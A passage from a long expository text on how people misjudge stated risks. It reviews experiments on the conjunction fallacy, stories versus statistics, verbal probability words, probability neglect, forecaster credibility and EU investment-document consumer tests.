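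When the two statements appear together, a reader might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore reworded the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still rated the longer one as more probable. They also gave physicians lists of symptoms that a patient might have. On average, 91% of the answers ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone. Afterwards, 60 of 62 physicians confirmed that they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one. People also made the error when they could win money. Students were offered $25 if they bet on a sequence of die rolls that came up, and 65% chose a sequence that contained a shorter option from the same list, so it could win only if the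 shorter one did too.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, focus instead on the word "probability", which in everyday speech can mean that something is plausible or makes a credible story. They argue that Linda's description would be irrelevant to a question about mathematical probability, so a cooperative listener assumes the question is about plausibility and can choose the feminist bank teller without making a mistake.

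To test this, they gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 made the usual choice of the longer statement. They then asked the students to explain the problem to an imaginary person who did not know the German word for "probability". Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had chosen the longer statement gave none. The sample is small, and the students explained the word after answering, so some may have been describing how they had reached their answer.

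The health survey is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of "probability", because one version avoided the word. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Hertwig and Gigerenzer classify percentages as mathematical quantities, yet 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the men who met both conditions than for those who had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 25% when the questions were about "how many of the 100 participants", and to 11% when students also first estimated how many participants were over 55.

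Tversky and Kahneman think that counting individuals helps people see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer instead credit the word "frequency", which doesn't have the non-mathematical meanings of "probability", and they report further experiments in support. Both could be right about different problems. The meaning of "probability" may well explain much of the Linda result, but it can't explain why errors became so much rarer when the students switched from percentages to counts. The forecasting results are also hard to attribute to wording. Participants chose percentages from a scale, and each saw only one version of an event, so those who read only about a break in relations had no reason to exclude an invasion of Poland.

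### When the reader has both a statistic and stories

Readers in the conjunction experiments were given no statistic. Other experiments give readers both a statistic and individual stories about the same risk, then measure which influences them more. Psychologists call it narrative bias when the stories have more influence than so few cases justify.

In the first experiment of *The narrative bias revisited*, Betsch and colleagues told 277 students at the University of Erfurt that a vaccine against an invented disease had either a 5% or a 40% chance of side effects, and illustrated the figure with a picture of 100 shapes. The students then read 20 posts from a simulated online forum. Either one or eight of the posts reported side effects, so the posts either matched the statistic or contradicted it. Each student answered three questions about the risk, but the main analysis covered only the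 question they answered first, which varied from student to student.

| First question | Effect of the statistic | Effect of the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of side effects, as a percentage | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Chance of side effects, on a seven-point scale with verbal labels | 0.56 | 0.16 (not statistically significant) |
| Risk of the vaccination, on a line without numbers | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The effects are in standard deviations, so a figure of 0.81 means that the answer rose by 0.81 standard deviations for each one-standard-deviation increase in the information. Students relied mainly on the statistic when they gave a percentage, but the posts had more influence when they marked how risky the vaccination was. About 96% of the students could repeat the statistic correctly, so forgetting does not explain this difference. The order of the questions also mattered, since students who had to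 estimate the probability first relied more on the statistic (0.51) than on the posts (0.16) when they later marked the risk.

The posts should have raised the estimated risk only slightly. If the 5% came from a trial with 1,000 people, then 50 of them had side effects. Adding the 20 posts, eight of which reported side effects, makes 58 cases among 1,020 people, or 5.7%. Even this increase gives the posts too much weight, because people who have had side effects are probably more likely to post about them.

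The second experiment, with 464 online participants, kept the statistic at 20% and varied the posts. Perceived risk rose with the share of posts that reported side effects, but not with their number. Four bad reports out of ten had about the same effect as eight out of twenty. People seem to treat the posts as a second sample and estimate a rate from it, rather than simply count the bad reports, and to give that rate more weight than such a small sample deserves.

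Betsch and colleagues also checked whether participants used the posts only because the experimenters had put them there. Some participants could skip the forum, but 78% of them still read it, and the posts influenced their perceived risk as strongly as when reading was compulsory. Moving the statistic to the end also made no difference. These results weaken the conversational explanation but don't rule it out, because the experimenters still supplied the posts.

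In this second experiment, people who considered the vaccination riskier were less willing to have it (a correlation of −0.41), but participants' percentage estimates were unrelated to their willingness (0.01). The vaccine was imaginary and nobody had to act, so this is weak evidence about behaviour. However, it suggests that every reader could learn the correct percentage from a document and still base their decision mostly on the stories.

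Stories can affect how severe a harm seems separately from how likely it seems. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, describes a vaccine study in which stories lowered the perceived chance of side effects but raised their perceived severity. Highly emotional stories had more influence on perceived risk, but richer ones did not. Length and vivid detail may therefore have little effect unless they also evoke an emotion or, as with Mr F., supply a cause.

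### Attack forecasts with and without the evidence

An intelligence forecast is closer to a published risk scenario than a forum post is, because it describes one possible event and the reasons for expecting it. In *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, 2007), participants read simulated forecasts of terrorist attacks that combined a narrative summary with numerical estimates of likelihood and potential harm. In one study, the stated likelihood was 5% or 20%, and readers received a summary of the threat either alone or with the evidence behind it.

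Readers found forecasts with numbers more useful than purely narrative ones, but the narrative evidence affected their judgements of risk and likelihood more than the stated likelihood did. People may therefore ask for a probability and say they value it, then make limited use of it.

The effect depended on how comfortable readers were with numbers. *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009) describes two further studies, which found that more numerate people relied more on the stated likelihood and less numerate people relied more on the narrative. Slides from Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, describe one experiment in which 58 participants read three forecasts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10%, each with a worst case of 1,000 deaths and injuries and $50 million in damage. Among the less numerate, perceived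 likelihood hardly changed between the 1% and 10% forecasts and instead followed their impression of the narrative. Since 91% of the participants were graduate students, "less numerate" here does not mean poorly educated.

In another experiment by Dieckmann's group, perceived risk increased both with the stated probability and when readers received a narrative containing the logic and evidence behind the assessment, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. If analysts had already used that evidence to arrive at a probability of 5%, a reader who raises it to 10% after reading the evidence has counted the evidence twice.

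### Cases where frequencies had more effect

Detailed stories do not always influence people more than frequencies do. In an experiment on sexually transmitted infections, people felt more susceptible to chlamydia after reading how frequent it was, while a scenario seemed to have this effect only on participants who were not in an intimate relationship. Neither kind of information changed how susceptible people felt to HIV. The researchers considered the severity of the disease and defensive reactions as possible explanations. A person who finds an infection frightening may resist the idea that she could catch it, however the warning is worded. Someone in a steady relationship can also dismiss a scenario about a new partner as irrelevant to her, but a frequency that covers everyone her age is harder to dismiss.

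Research on persuasion is divided too. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* cites reviews that found stories more persuasive than statistics, but also an experiment and a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that found the opposite. *Vaccine communication* describes a meta-analysis of health messages in which stories had a small effect overall. Audio and video stories changed attitudes and behaviour, while printed ones had no significant effect. It also describes an experiment in which people felt more susceptible to the virus HPV after a message that combined a story with statistics than after a message with only one of them. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* reports that stories in medical decision aids generally affected perceived risk and intentions more than statistics did.

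These findings are only indirectly relevant to risk scenarios because they concern persuasion rather than judged likelihood. A story can persuade someone to get vaccinated by making the disease seem worse, or the injection easier, without changing how likely she thinks infection is. Still, the results for printed stories were weak, so a scenario in a PDF may not overwhelm the numbers beside it.

### Imagining the risk in one's own life

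Most of these experiments had people read about strangers, but Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people write about themselves. Their system uses a language model to turn a participant's circumstances into the opening of a story, then suggests short continuations while the participant writes the rest.

The first experiment had 1,007 participants. One group used the system for about six minutes to write about a specialist appointment that was 14 months away because of cuts to medical training grants. The second experiment had 894 participants, and its story was about an ordinary day during a cyberattack on satellites. In both experiments, one comparison group read a ready-made story on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

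Writing about their own lives made the issue feel closer to participants. Closeness was higher than with the ready-made story by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites, and higher than with unrelated writing by 0.80 and 0.90. Policy attitudes changed less consistently. For satellites, the system increased support for protective policies by 0.54 standard deviations over the ready-made story and 0.67 over unrelated writing. For science funding, the differences were 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 difference was not statistically significant.

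Neither experiment measured perceived likelihood. The closeness questions measured whether people could clearly imagine the effects on themselves and whether the issue felt relevant to their lives. The attitude questions covered topics such as the importance of the issue, public spending and, for satellites, voting. The attitude questions come nearest to measuring concern, although none measured how worried people were. A participant could vividly imagine a day without card payments and still give a satellite attack a one in a thousand chance. According to the availability account, imagining such a day would raise that estimate, but these experiments can't confirm it.

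The participants' comments also show that detail can make a story less believable, at least when it clashes with what readers know. Of 78 substantive complaints about the satellite exercise, 29 were about implausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The 14-month wait for a specialist helped some people picture the harm, but it gave others a specific claim to reject, which a vague scenario would not have done.

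### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers word the question. Betsch and colleagues gave people the same statistic and the same posts, and whether the statistic or the posts mattered more depended on whether people gave a percentage or rated the risk. Someone asked for a percentage can repeat the one on the page. Someone asked to rate the risk may also consider how bad the harm would be, and stories usually contain more information about that. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the chlamydia experiment measured how susceptible people *felt*, and the frequencies still had more effect.

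Numeracy explains some of the rest. In Betsch and colleagues' first experiment, the posts influenced percentage estimates only among people who rated their own numerical ability as low. In the second, which measured numeracy with a mathematical test, the posts influenced perceived risk less among more numerate people. Statistical training helps less when there is no number to use. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% made the conjunction error when Tversky and Kahneman put the two statements about Linda side by side. When people saw just one of the statements in a longer list, trained and untrained groups gave similar answers. A published scenario normally appears without a shorter version beside it, so nothing prompts even a statistician to compare the two.

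Control over the harm is another plausible reason. Drivers who read how a tired man drove off the road can ask whether they would have stopped to rest, while a national accident rate averages over careful and careless drivers. A story could therefore be more informative about risks that depend on one's own behaviour. Yet people have considerable control over their risk of chlamydia, and frequencies still had more effect in that case. None of these experiments varied how much control people had over the same harm, so the role of control remains uncertain.

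People might also give numbers more weight when a threat is larger and more remote. *How to Communicate Food Safety after Radiological Contamination* summarises research in which people preferred stories for personal issues and considered numbers more useful for abstract topics and distant threats such as climate change. But finding numbers useful doesn't mean being influenced more by them than by a story. The readers of the attack forecasts also found numbers useful, yet the narrative had more influence on their estimates, even though a terrorist attack is a large threat that no single reader can control. The scale of a threat alone is therefore a poor guide to which kind of information will influence people more.

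Whether the story contains real evidence also matters. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, participants judged how likely people with different characteristics were to die of the disease, based on descriptions of them. They ranked these people in the same order as experts did. When a description conflicted with the number beside it, answers varied widely. Calling this narrative bias would be unfair without knowing where the number came from, since an 80-year-old with heart disease faces a higher risk than the average patient.

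Suppose the 2% chance of a major outage comes from industry records, and the company's story mentions that its generator failed a test last month. If a failed test is three times as common before years with a major outage as before other years, the odds rise from 2:98 to 6:98, which gives a probability of about 5.8%. A reader would be right to raise her estimate to that level. If the company's analysts already took the test into account when they calculated the 2%, she should leave her estimate unchanged. If the generator failure in the story is only imagined, it adds no evidence about how likely a failure is, however vivid the description. A reader therefore needs to know whether the story reports a fact and whether the stated probability already includes it.

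## How stated probabilities are misread

Suppose the payments company removes the generator story from its annual report and publishes only the likelihood of a major outage. Readers can still misread that likelihood, even though they no longer have to estimate it themselves and have no vivid details to distract them from it. If the company writes "very unlikely", one person may take it to mean 5% and another 30%. If it writes "2%", readers can misunderstand what it is a percentage of, give it little weight because the outcome frightens them, or judge it against another percentage nearby.

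### One word, many numbers

The average probability that people assign to a word like "unlikely" can differ greatly between studies. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025), UK residents read "unlikely" in a climate forecast as 19% on average. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), North American participants read it as 48% on average in a financial adviser's forecast that a share price was unlikely to rise substantially. The standard deviation in that study was 27 percentage points, so many participants must have put "unlikely" above 50%.

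Organisations that express probabilities in words often publish a scale that gives each term a range of probabilities. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, compared three ways of showing readers such a scale with not showing it. Their 924 participants, about half of them Australians, read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the reports' writers had in mind.

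| Where readers could find the official range | Average overlap with that range | Best estimates inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

The overlap is the span shared by the reader's range and the official range, divided by the total span they cover together. "Very unlikely" officially means 5 to 20%. A reader who answers 1 to 15% shares 10 points of a 19-point span, an overlap of 53%. A reader who answers 10 to 15% has an overlap of only 33%, even though the whole answer falls within the official range, so the best estimates are the fairer measure.

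The link and the pop-up had little effect, partly because fewer than half of the participants used them. Those who opened the table did so for an average of two of the eight sentences. Even among people who used these aids, the overlap was only 44% for the table and 49% for the pop-up.

Some of the confusion comes from the scales themselves. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means anything above 66%, which includes everything that counts as "very likely". A reader could reasonably assume that "likely" stops where "very likely" begins. The ranges on the US intelligence scale don't overlap. Wintle and colleagues suggest this is one reason their participants did better than readers of IPCC sentences in earlier studies.

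Risk disclosures mostly describe low probabilities, and people disagree most about what the words for those mean. In the same experiment, best estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Participants also read "almost no chance" as a higher probability than its definition on the official scale. A company will therefore struggle to find a word that conveys a one in a thousand risk.

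Another remedy is to change the scale to match what people already think the words mean. Ho and colleagues found that British and Australian readers' best estimates fell inside the IPCC's ranges only about a quarter of the time, and they built a new scale from readers' answers. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Understanding Uncertainty*, the new scale made interpretations 63% more consistent in Britain and 100% in Australia. If those increases apply to the best estimates, about half would still fall outside the ranges.

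### Words, numbers or both

If a number in brackets helps, the company could drop the word and keep only the number. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants saw NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10 to 40% and "likely" means 60 to 90%. They then read an analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in other versions, die. The forecast gave the likelihood as a word, a numerical range, or both.

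Among people who had seen the full scale, 40% of those who read only the word gave a best estimate inside the intended range, compared with 69% of those who read a numerical range, with or without the word. Many who read only the word seemed unable to turn it into a number. About 37% of the word-only group answered almost exactly 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw both the word and the range and 6% of those who saw only the range. As a result, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were nearly the same.

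People who answer 50% may mean "I don't know". Some may also have repeated the "half" in the analyst's forecast, which was the only proportion given when the forecast had no numerical range. But the financial adviser's forecast did not mention a half, and answers for "unlikely" still averaged 48%.

The success of the numerical range is less impressive than it looks, because 31% of people gave a best estimate outside the range even though it stayed on the screen while they answered. Some of these answers were probably careless, because about a fifth of all participants gave a best estimate below their own lowest estimate or above their own highest.

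Adding a word to a number can also mislead readers. Mandel and Irwin describe a study of a cancer treatment in which people overestimated the risk far more when they read "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than when they read the number alone. If the payments company wants readers to believe the probability is 2%, this evidence doesn't support adding "very unlikely".

### What "unlikely" suggests besides a number

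Psychologists use "directionality" to describe whether a phrase draws attention to the chance that an event will happen or to the chance that it won't. "There is a small probability of a flood" does the first, while "a flood is unlikely" does the second, as does "not quite certain" in Teigen's oil-price forecasts.

Juanchich and colleagues tested its effects in eight experiments. In one, 301 people completed several tasks about climate forecasts. They chose a reason to finish a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because...". One reason against a flood was the area's distance from the river. They also judged whether a scientist who used the phrase in a television discussion agreed with the other scientists. Finally, they looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and chose an amount that fitted the phrase.

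| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the flood | Thought the scientist disagreed with the others | Chose a rise outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | 19% | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| "The likelihood is low" | 18% | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| "A small probability" | 15% | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| "A small possibility" | 15% | 21% | 22% | 23% |

People who choose a rise outside the projected range for "unlikely" are using the word correctly, since no model projects such a rise. But when scientists use the same word for an outcome that their models do project, perhaps in one case out of five, readers may treat that outcome as if there were no evidence for it.

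In another experiment, 802 people read a forecast, attributed to the IPCC, about whether global warming would reach 3 °C. When it called 3 °C of warming "unlikely", they estimated that 42 out of 100 climate scientists would agree with the forecast. The estimate was 59 when the forecast gave "a small probability" and 62 when it gave "a 10–33% probability". When it said that warming would "likely" *not* reach 3 °C, the estimate was 40, no higher than for "unlikely".

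The effect on perceived agreement disappeared for temperature forecasts based on high greenhouse gas emissions, which predicted more warming than people expected, and it was not significant for forecasts of winter rain and snow. The four IPCC forecasts caused similar levels of concern, but in a later experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". In an earlier study that used a computer game, people were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability".

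Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases such as "a low probability of severe drought", which is similar to Teigen's advice. But in one of their supplementary experiments, 47% of people asked to choose an outcome to fit "a low probability" picked one beyond the projected range, compared with 41% for "the probability is low" and 19% for "a small chance". "Small" therefore seems safer than "low", though the evidence is weak because the experiment compared word orders, not these two words.

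### A percentage of what?

A percentage can mislead readers who don't know what it is a percentage of. A forecaster who gives "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" normally means that it rains on 30% of days with that forecast. A reader could instead think that rain will fall on 30% of the region, or for 30% of the day. Someone who thinks it means 30% of the day will expect rain for about seven hours, when the forecaster thinks the day will probably be dry.

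The same confusion can make a risk look much smaller than it is. If an AI model gives dangerous help in 2% of test runs and attempts are independent, a person who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting that help at least once. A reader might instead assume that 2% of the people who seek such help will get it.

Relative risks leave out the starting probability. Heard and Rakow (2022), in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, quote a US public health statement that the rate of death from COVID-19 was 600 times higher among people aged 85 and over than among those aged 18 to 29. That statement would be true if the younger group's risk were 1 in 100,000 and the older group's 0.6%, but also if the risks were 1 in 10,000 and 6%.

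In tests, stating probabilities as counts of cases has reduced some of these mistakes. It helped the gynaecologists in the mammogram test, who were given the false-positive rate as a percentage of women *without* cancer but asked about women with a positive result. The payments company could write "in 2 out of 100 years like the next one, we would expect at least one outage costing €10 million or more".

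### When the outcome is frightening

People who understand what a percentage refers to may still give it little weight if the outcome frightens them. Researchers call this probability neglect, or insensitivity to probability if the number has some influence on them.

Heard and Rakow describe an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical risk of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock.

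| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% risk | Median payment at a 99% risk |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid losing $20 when the probability was 1%, but only about half as much when it was 99%. If they had simply considered the shock worse, they would have paid more to avoid it at both probabilities. Fear of the shock seems to have made a small risk feel large, and raising the risk further then added little.

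Heard and Rakow looked for the same pattern with realistic risk information. They gave 85 students graphs with identical figures, some labelled as the risk of lung cancer from smoking and others as the risk of a car crash from speeding. Ratings of risk rose with the figures in both cases, but less for cancer. The effect was much weaker than in the shock experiment, and the rating scale may explain part of it. The cancer ratings started higher, so they had less room to rise before reaching the top of the scale, "maximal risk possible".

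In a follow-up with 100 people, the difference between cancer and car crashes was clear when participants read one figure at a time in a sentence, but not statistically significant when they saw all the figures in a table or graph. However, the three formats did not differ significantly from one another, and the study was too small to detect modest differences. Tables and graphs may help people notice how much a frightening risk has changed, but this is unproven.

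The shock experiment suggests that reducing the risk of a frightening scenario from 2% to 0.2% might hardly reassure readers, even though it removes nine tenths of the danger.

### The percentage next to it

Readers also judge whether a percentage is large or small by comparing it with others. In one experiment in Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad's *Context and the Interpretation of Likelihood Information*, 188 students read about invented diseases. In every version, a disease affected 12% of women, but it affected either 4% or 20% of men. Students considered women more vulnerable to the disease when the rate among men was 4% than when it was 20%.

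Students made the same mistake in a diagnosis. A woman had one of two diseases, each of which affected 12% of women, so the rates among men were irrelevant. Yet 71% chose a stomach disease when it was the rarer of the two among men, compared with 44% when it was the more common. In most comparisons, the rates students remembered for the groups they were judging did not change, so faulty memory does not explain the result well. Later experiments by Windschitl and colleagues also showed that people's sense of vulnerability could conflict with the rates they knew.

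Alternative outcomes can have this effect even when no second risk figure is given. Windschitl and colleagues describe a jar with two chocolate chip cookies and seven others. People felt less certain that a girl would draw a chocolate chip cookie when the other seven were all oatmeal than when each was a different kind, although the chance was 2 in 9 in both cases.

The payments company's 2% chance of an outage would probably look reassuring beside an industry average of 5% and alarming beside one of 0.5%. An investor choosing between companies needs that comparison, but the manager deciding how much outage insurance to buy doesn't, because a 2% chance of losing €10 million is an expected loss of €200,000 whatever the industry average is.

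### Credibility after the outcome

In earlier experiments by Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark, people rated a forecaster after an event the forecaster had considered improbable took place. They rated the forecaster as more credible if the forecast had said "20%" or "10–30%" than if it had said "unlikely". People who publish forecasts may therefore have less reason to worry that a number will make them look foolish if the improbable event occurs. The experiments did not test forecasts that turned out well.

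Collins and Mandel tested forecasts stated in words and in numbers. Participants imagined following a financial adviser's forecast about a share price and then learned whether the price had risen. In the first experiment, with 258 people, the adviser called a substantial rise "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it "about a 20%" or "about a 70%" chance. The second experiment, with 601 people, changed the numbers to 25% and 75%. Participants rated the forecast's accuracy, the adviser's share of the credit or blame, and their trust in the adviser.

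| Forecast of a rise | Share price | More credible format | Difference in standard deviations (first and second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | Rose | Number | 0.96 and 0.80 |
| Low probability | Fell | Word | 0.80 and 0.46 |
| High probability | Rose or fell | No clear difference | |

Directionality explains this pattern. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy, and people give clear advice more credit when it turns out right and more blame when it turns out wrong. "A 20% chance" is more ambiguous because it also draws attention to the possible gain. With high probabilities, words and numbers both suggest buying, so the choice between them makes little difference.

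A price rise does not prove that a 20% forecast was wrong, because the price should rise after one in five such forecasts. The Brier score, one way to score forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 20% gets a penalty of 0.64 if the price rises and 0.04 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 20%, the average penalty is 0.16. An adviser who claimed there was no chance of a rise would average 0.20, so an honest adviser would score better over many forecasts, but the participants saw only one.

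The results suggest that the payments company has an incentive to write "unlikely" instead of "2%". In the 98 years out of 100 without a major outage, "unlikely" would earn it more credit. The number would protect it only in the other two years, when its credibility matters most. This is an inference, because the experiments tested advice about a possible gain rather than forecasts of harm, and no participant saw a probability as low as 2%.

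### Do ranges solve false precision?

Another common objection is that exact numbers make authors seem to know more than they do. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, whose members at first resisted adding numbers to their reports because percentages might look scientifically calculated or measured. The members later grew used to the numbers, which also made their uncertainty more transparent. But that does not show that readers stopped overrating the numbers' precision.

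The concern is often justified. Suppose the company's 2% comes from one major outage in 50 years of records from similar companies. If those years are independent and equally risky, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to nearly 11%. A manager who can buy full cover against a €10 million loss for €300,000 would break even, on average, at a probability of 3%. From the 2% alone, she would conclude that the insurance costs more than it is worth, but the interval includes values on both sides of 3%, so the records can't settle the question.

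Publishing a range avoids implying false precision and seems to reduce credibility very little. The "10–30%" forecast protected forecasters' credibility after an unexpected outcome, as "20%" did, and readers inferred at least as much scientific agreement from the IPCC's "10–33%" as from "a small probability".

Ranges still leave much for the reader to interpret. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, people thought the analyst was equally precise whether they saw a numerical range or a word. Their lowest and highest estimates were about 32 points apart on average, with no significant difference between the formats. This also weakens the argument that words convey imprecision better. A wide range can also make the author seem unsure. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019) found in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals may be more likely...* that people can regard a wide interval as less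 certain even though it is more likely to contain the true value. Readers also make different assumptions about how likely each value in a range is, so a manager who sees only "0.05% to 11%" might settle on the middle, about 5.5%, and buy the insurance.

Giving a best estimate with its range and source would answer more of the objection than giving a range alone. The company could write "about 2%, based on one such outage in 50 comparable years; the true figure could be from under 0.1% to 11%". None of the experiments described here tested that combination.

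| Error | Format that causes it | Tested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading different numbers into one word | Verbal probability | A range in brackets raised correct best estimates from 59% to 82% (Wintle and colleagues). |
| Answering "50%" whatever the word | Verbal probability | A numerical range alone cut such answers from 37% to 6% (Mandel and Irwin). |
| Suspecting that experts disagree | "Unlikely" | "A small probability" raised perceived agreement from 42 to 59 scientists out of 100, and "10–33%" raised it to 62 (Juanchich and colleagues). |
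| Thinking of outcomes beyond the evidence | "Unlikely" | "A small probability" cut such choices from 61% to 21% (Juanchich and colleagues). |
| Using the wrong reference class | Percentage of an unclear group | Converting percentages to counts raised gynaecologists' correct answers from about 21% to 87%. |
| Responding weakly to changes in probability | Number attached to a frightening outcome | Tables and graphs showed promise, but the formats did not differ significantly (Heard and Rakow). |
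| Judging a risk by a neighbouring figure | Percentages side by side | No tested remedy; people's feelings could conflict with the rates they knew (Windschitl and colleagues). |
| Losing trust in a forecaster after an improbable event | "Unlikely" | A number preserved more credibility, but earned less when the event did not happen (Collins and Mandel). |
| Seeing more precision than the evidence supports | Single exact number | A range also protected credibility, but no experiment here measured whether it corrected the impression of precision. |

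## Consumer tests of investment disclosures

Most of the experiments described so far gave people a sentence or two about an invented risk. Financial regulators have tested whole disclosure documents on thousands of people, in versions with and without likelihoods.

Since January 2018, EU law has required a key information document (KID) for packaged retail investment products. These include investment funds, insurance policies with an investment component, and structured products, whose return follows a formula that often depends on share prices. The KID can be at most three A4 pages long and must include performance scenarios, which show how much an investor might get back under different market conditions.

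### What the 2020 test compared

The European Commission's *Consumer testing services* (2020) reports an online test that the research company DevStat ran with 7,684 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden. All of them made or shared the financial decisions in their households, but only about a third had experience of buying financial products. The test used 11 example products (three funds, four structured products and four insurance products) and 10 versions of the key information document (KID).

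For each type of product, one version used the official format of the time, an unweighted table, which did not give the likelihood of any scenario. The table showed an amount for each of four scenarios (stress, unfavourable, moderate and favourable) at three dates, the last of which was the end of the recommended holding period.

Another version also stated how many times out of 100 an investor would end up with less than the amount shown for each of the unfavourable, moderate and favourable scenarios. It left out the two earlier dates and replaced the stress scenario with the minimum amount the investor was guaranteed to receive. The table below uses invented amounts for a €10,000 investment.

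| Scenario | Amount after five years | Likelihood, as stated in the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | €8,900 | 10 times out of 100, you would get less |
| Moderate | €11,700 | 50 times out of 100, you would get less |
| Favourable | €15,300 | 90 times out of 100, you would get less |

The remaining versions kept the likelihoods and added a graph of past performance for funds and insurance products, or illustrative scenarios for structured products. These scenarios were worked examples of how the investment could turn out well or badly.

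Participants compared pairs of products and then answered questions about individual documents. They spent a median of two and a half minutes on the first set of comprehension questions, so the results reflect fairly quick reading, which is probably how most people read a KID.

### Likelihoods that readers supplied themselves

DevStat asked participants to imagine investing €10,000 in a product at 100 independent points in time, and to say in how many of those cases they would end up with less than the unfavourable scenario. The unweighted table doesn't contain the answer, and the European Commission's report calls "not clear" the most accurate response. Of the 817 people who read the unweighted document for a fund, only 23.5% chose "not clear", while the rest gave a number. The results were almost the same for structured products (23.0%) and insurance products (22.2%).

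An earlier test found much the same with a simpler question. For the European Commission's *Consumer testing study of the possible new format and content* (2015), London Economics and Ipsos surveyed people in ten EU countries while the KID rules were being drafted. They asked whether the positive, neutral or negative scenario was the most likely, or whether all three were equally likely. Two of the four draft documents gave no probabilities, yet only 26% and 24% of their readers said the answer was not clear. In an earlier phase of the study, participants saw only the performance section, and about 25% gave that answer for each of the three formats without probabilities.

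About three quarters of readers supplied a likelihood in each of two studies, which were five years apart and used different questions. Both questionnaires offered "not clear" as an answer, so the researchers didn't force people to invent a likelihood. Still, people who take surveys may feel that "not clear" is an admission of failure, and some probably answer without looking for the information. Among readers of the fund document that did state the likelihoods, 14.2% still said the answer was not clear. The 76.5% is therefore best taken as the share of people who will put a number on a scenario when asked, some of whom may not have thought about likelihood before the question.

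According to the European Commission's summary of the 2015 study, participants seemed clearly motivated to find out how probable the scenarios were, but the summary doesn't report what they assumed. The main results count all wrong answers together, whether a person considered all three scenarios equally likely or picked the neutral one. The 2020 results don't show whether readers put the chance of a poor outcome too high or too low. The tests therefore show that readers often infer probabilities for the scenarios, but not what those probabilities are.

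### What changed when the likelihoods were there

Stating the likelihoods helped, but most readers still answered incorrectly. DevStat asked a direct question, how often an investor would get less than the unfavourable scenario, and a reversed one, how often she would get more than the favourable scenario.

| Question | Product | Correct without likelihoods | Correct with likelihoods | Difference in percentage points |
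|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than the unfavourable scenario | Funds | 11.8% | 28.0% | 16.3 |
| | Structured products | 11.2% | 19.2% | 8.0 |
| | Insurance products | 10.9% | 27.0% | 16.1 |
| More than the favourable scenario | Funds | 13.7% | 22.9% | 9.2 |
| | Structured products | 8.6% | 12.5% | 3.9 |
| | Insurance products | 11.1% | 22.5% | 11.4 |

Readers of the unweighted table did not see the likelihood and could only guess or infer it. Their answers counted as "correct" if they matched the likelihood in the other version, so their scores show how often people are right without the information.

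A reader can answer the direct question without understanding the likelihoods, by finding the word "unfavourable" in the invented table above and copying the 10 beside it. For the reversed question, the reader has to subtract 90 from 100, because the table shows that 90 investments out of 100 end up below the favourable amount. The European Commission's report therefore uses the reversed question to estimate how many people understood the likelihoods. It subtracts the share who answered correctly without seeing the likelihoods from the share who answered correctly after seeing them, which gives 9% for funds, 4% for structured products and 11% for insurance products.

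This simple subtraction slightly underestimates understanding, because people who understand the table have no need to guess. If a share *u* of readers understand it and the rest are right as often as people without the information (a share *g*), then

share correct = u + (1 − u) × g

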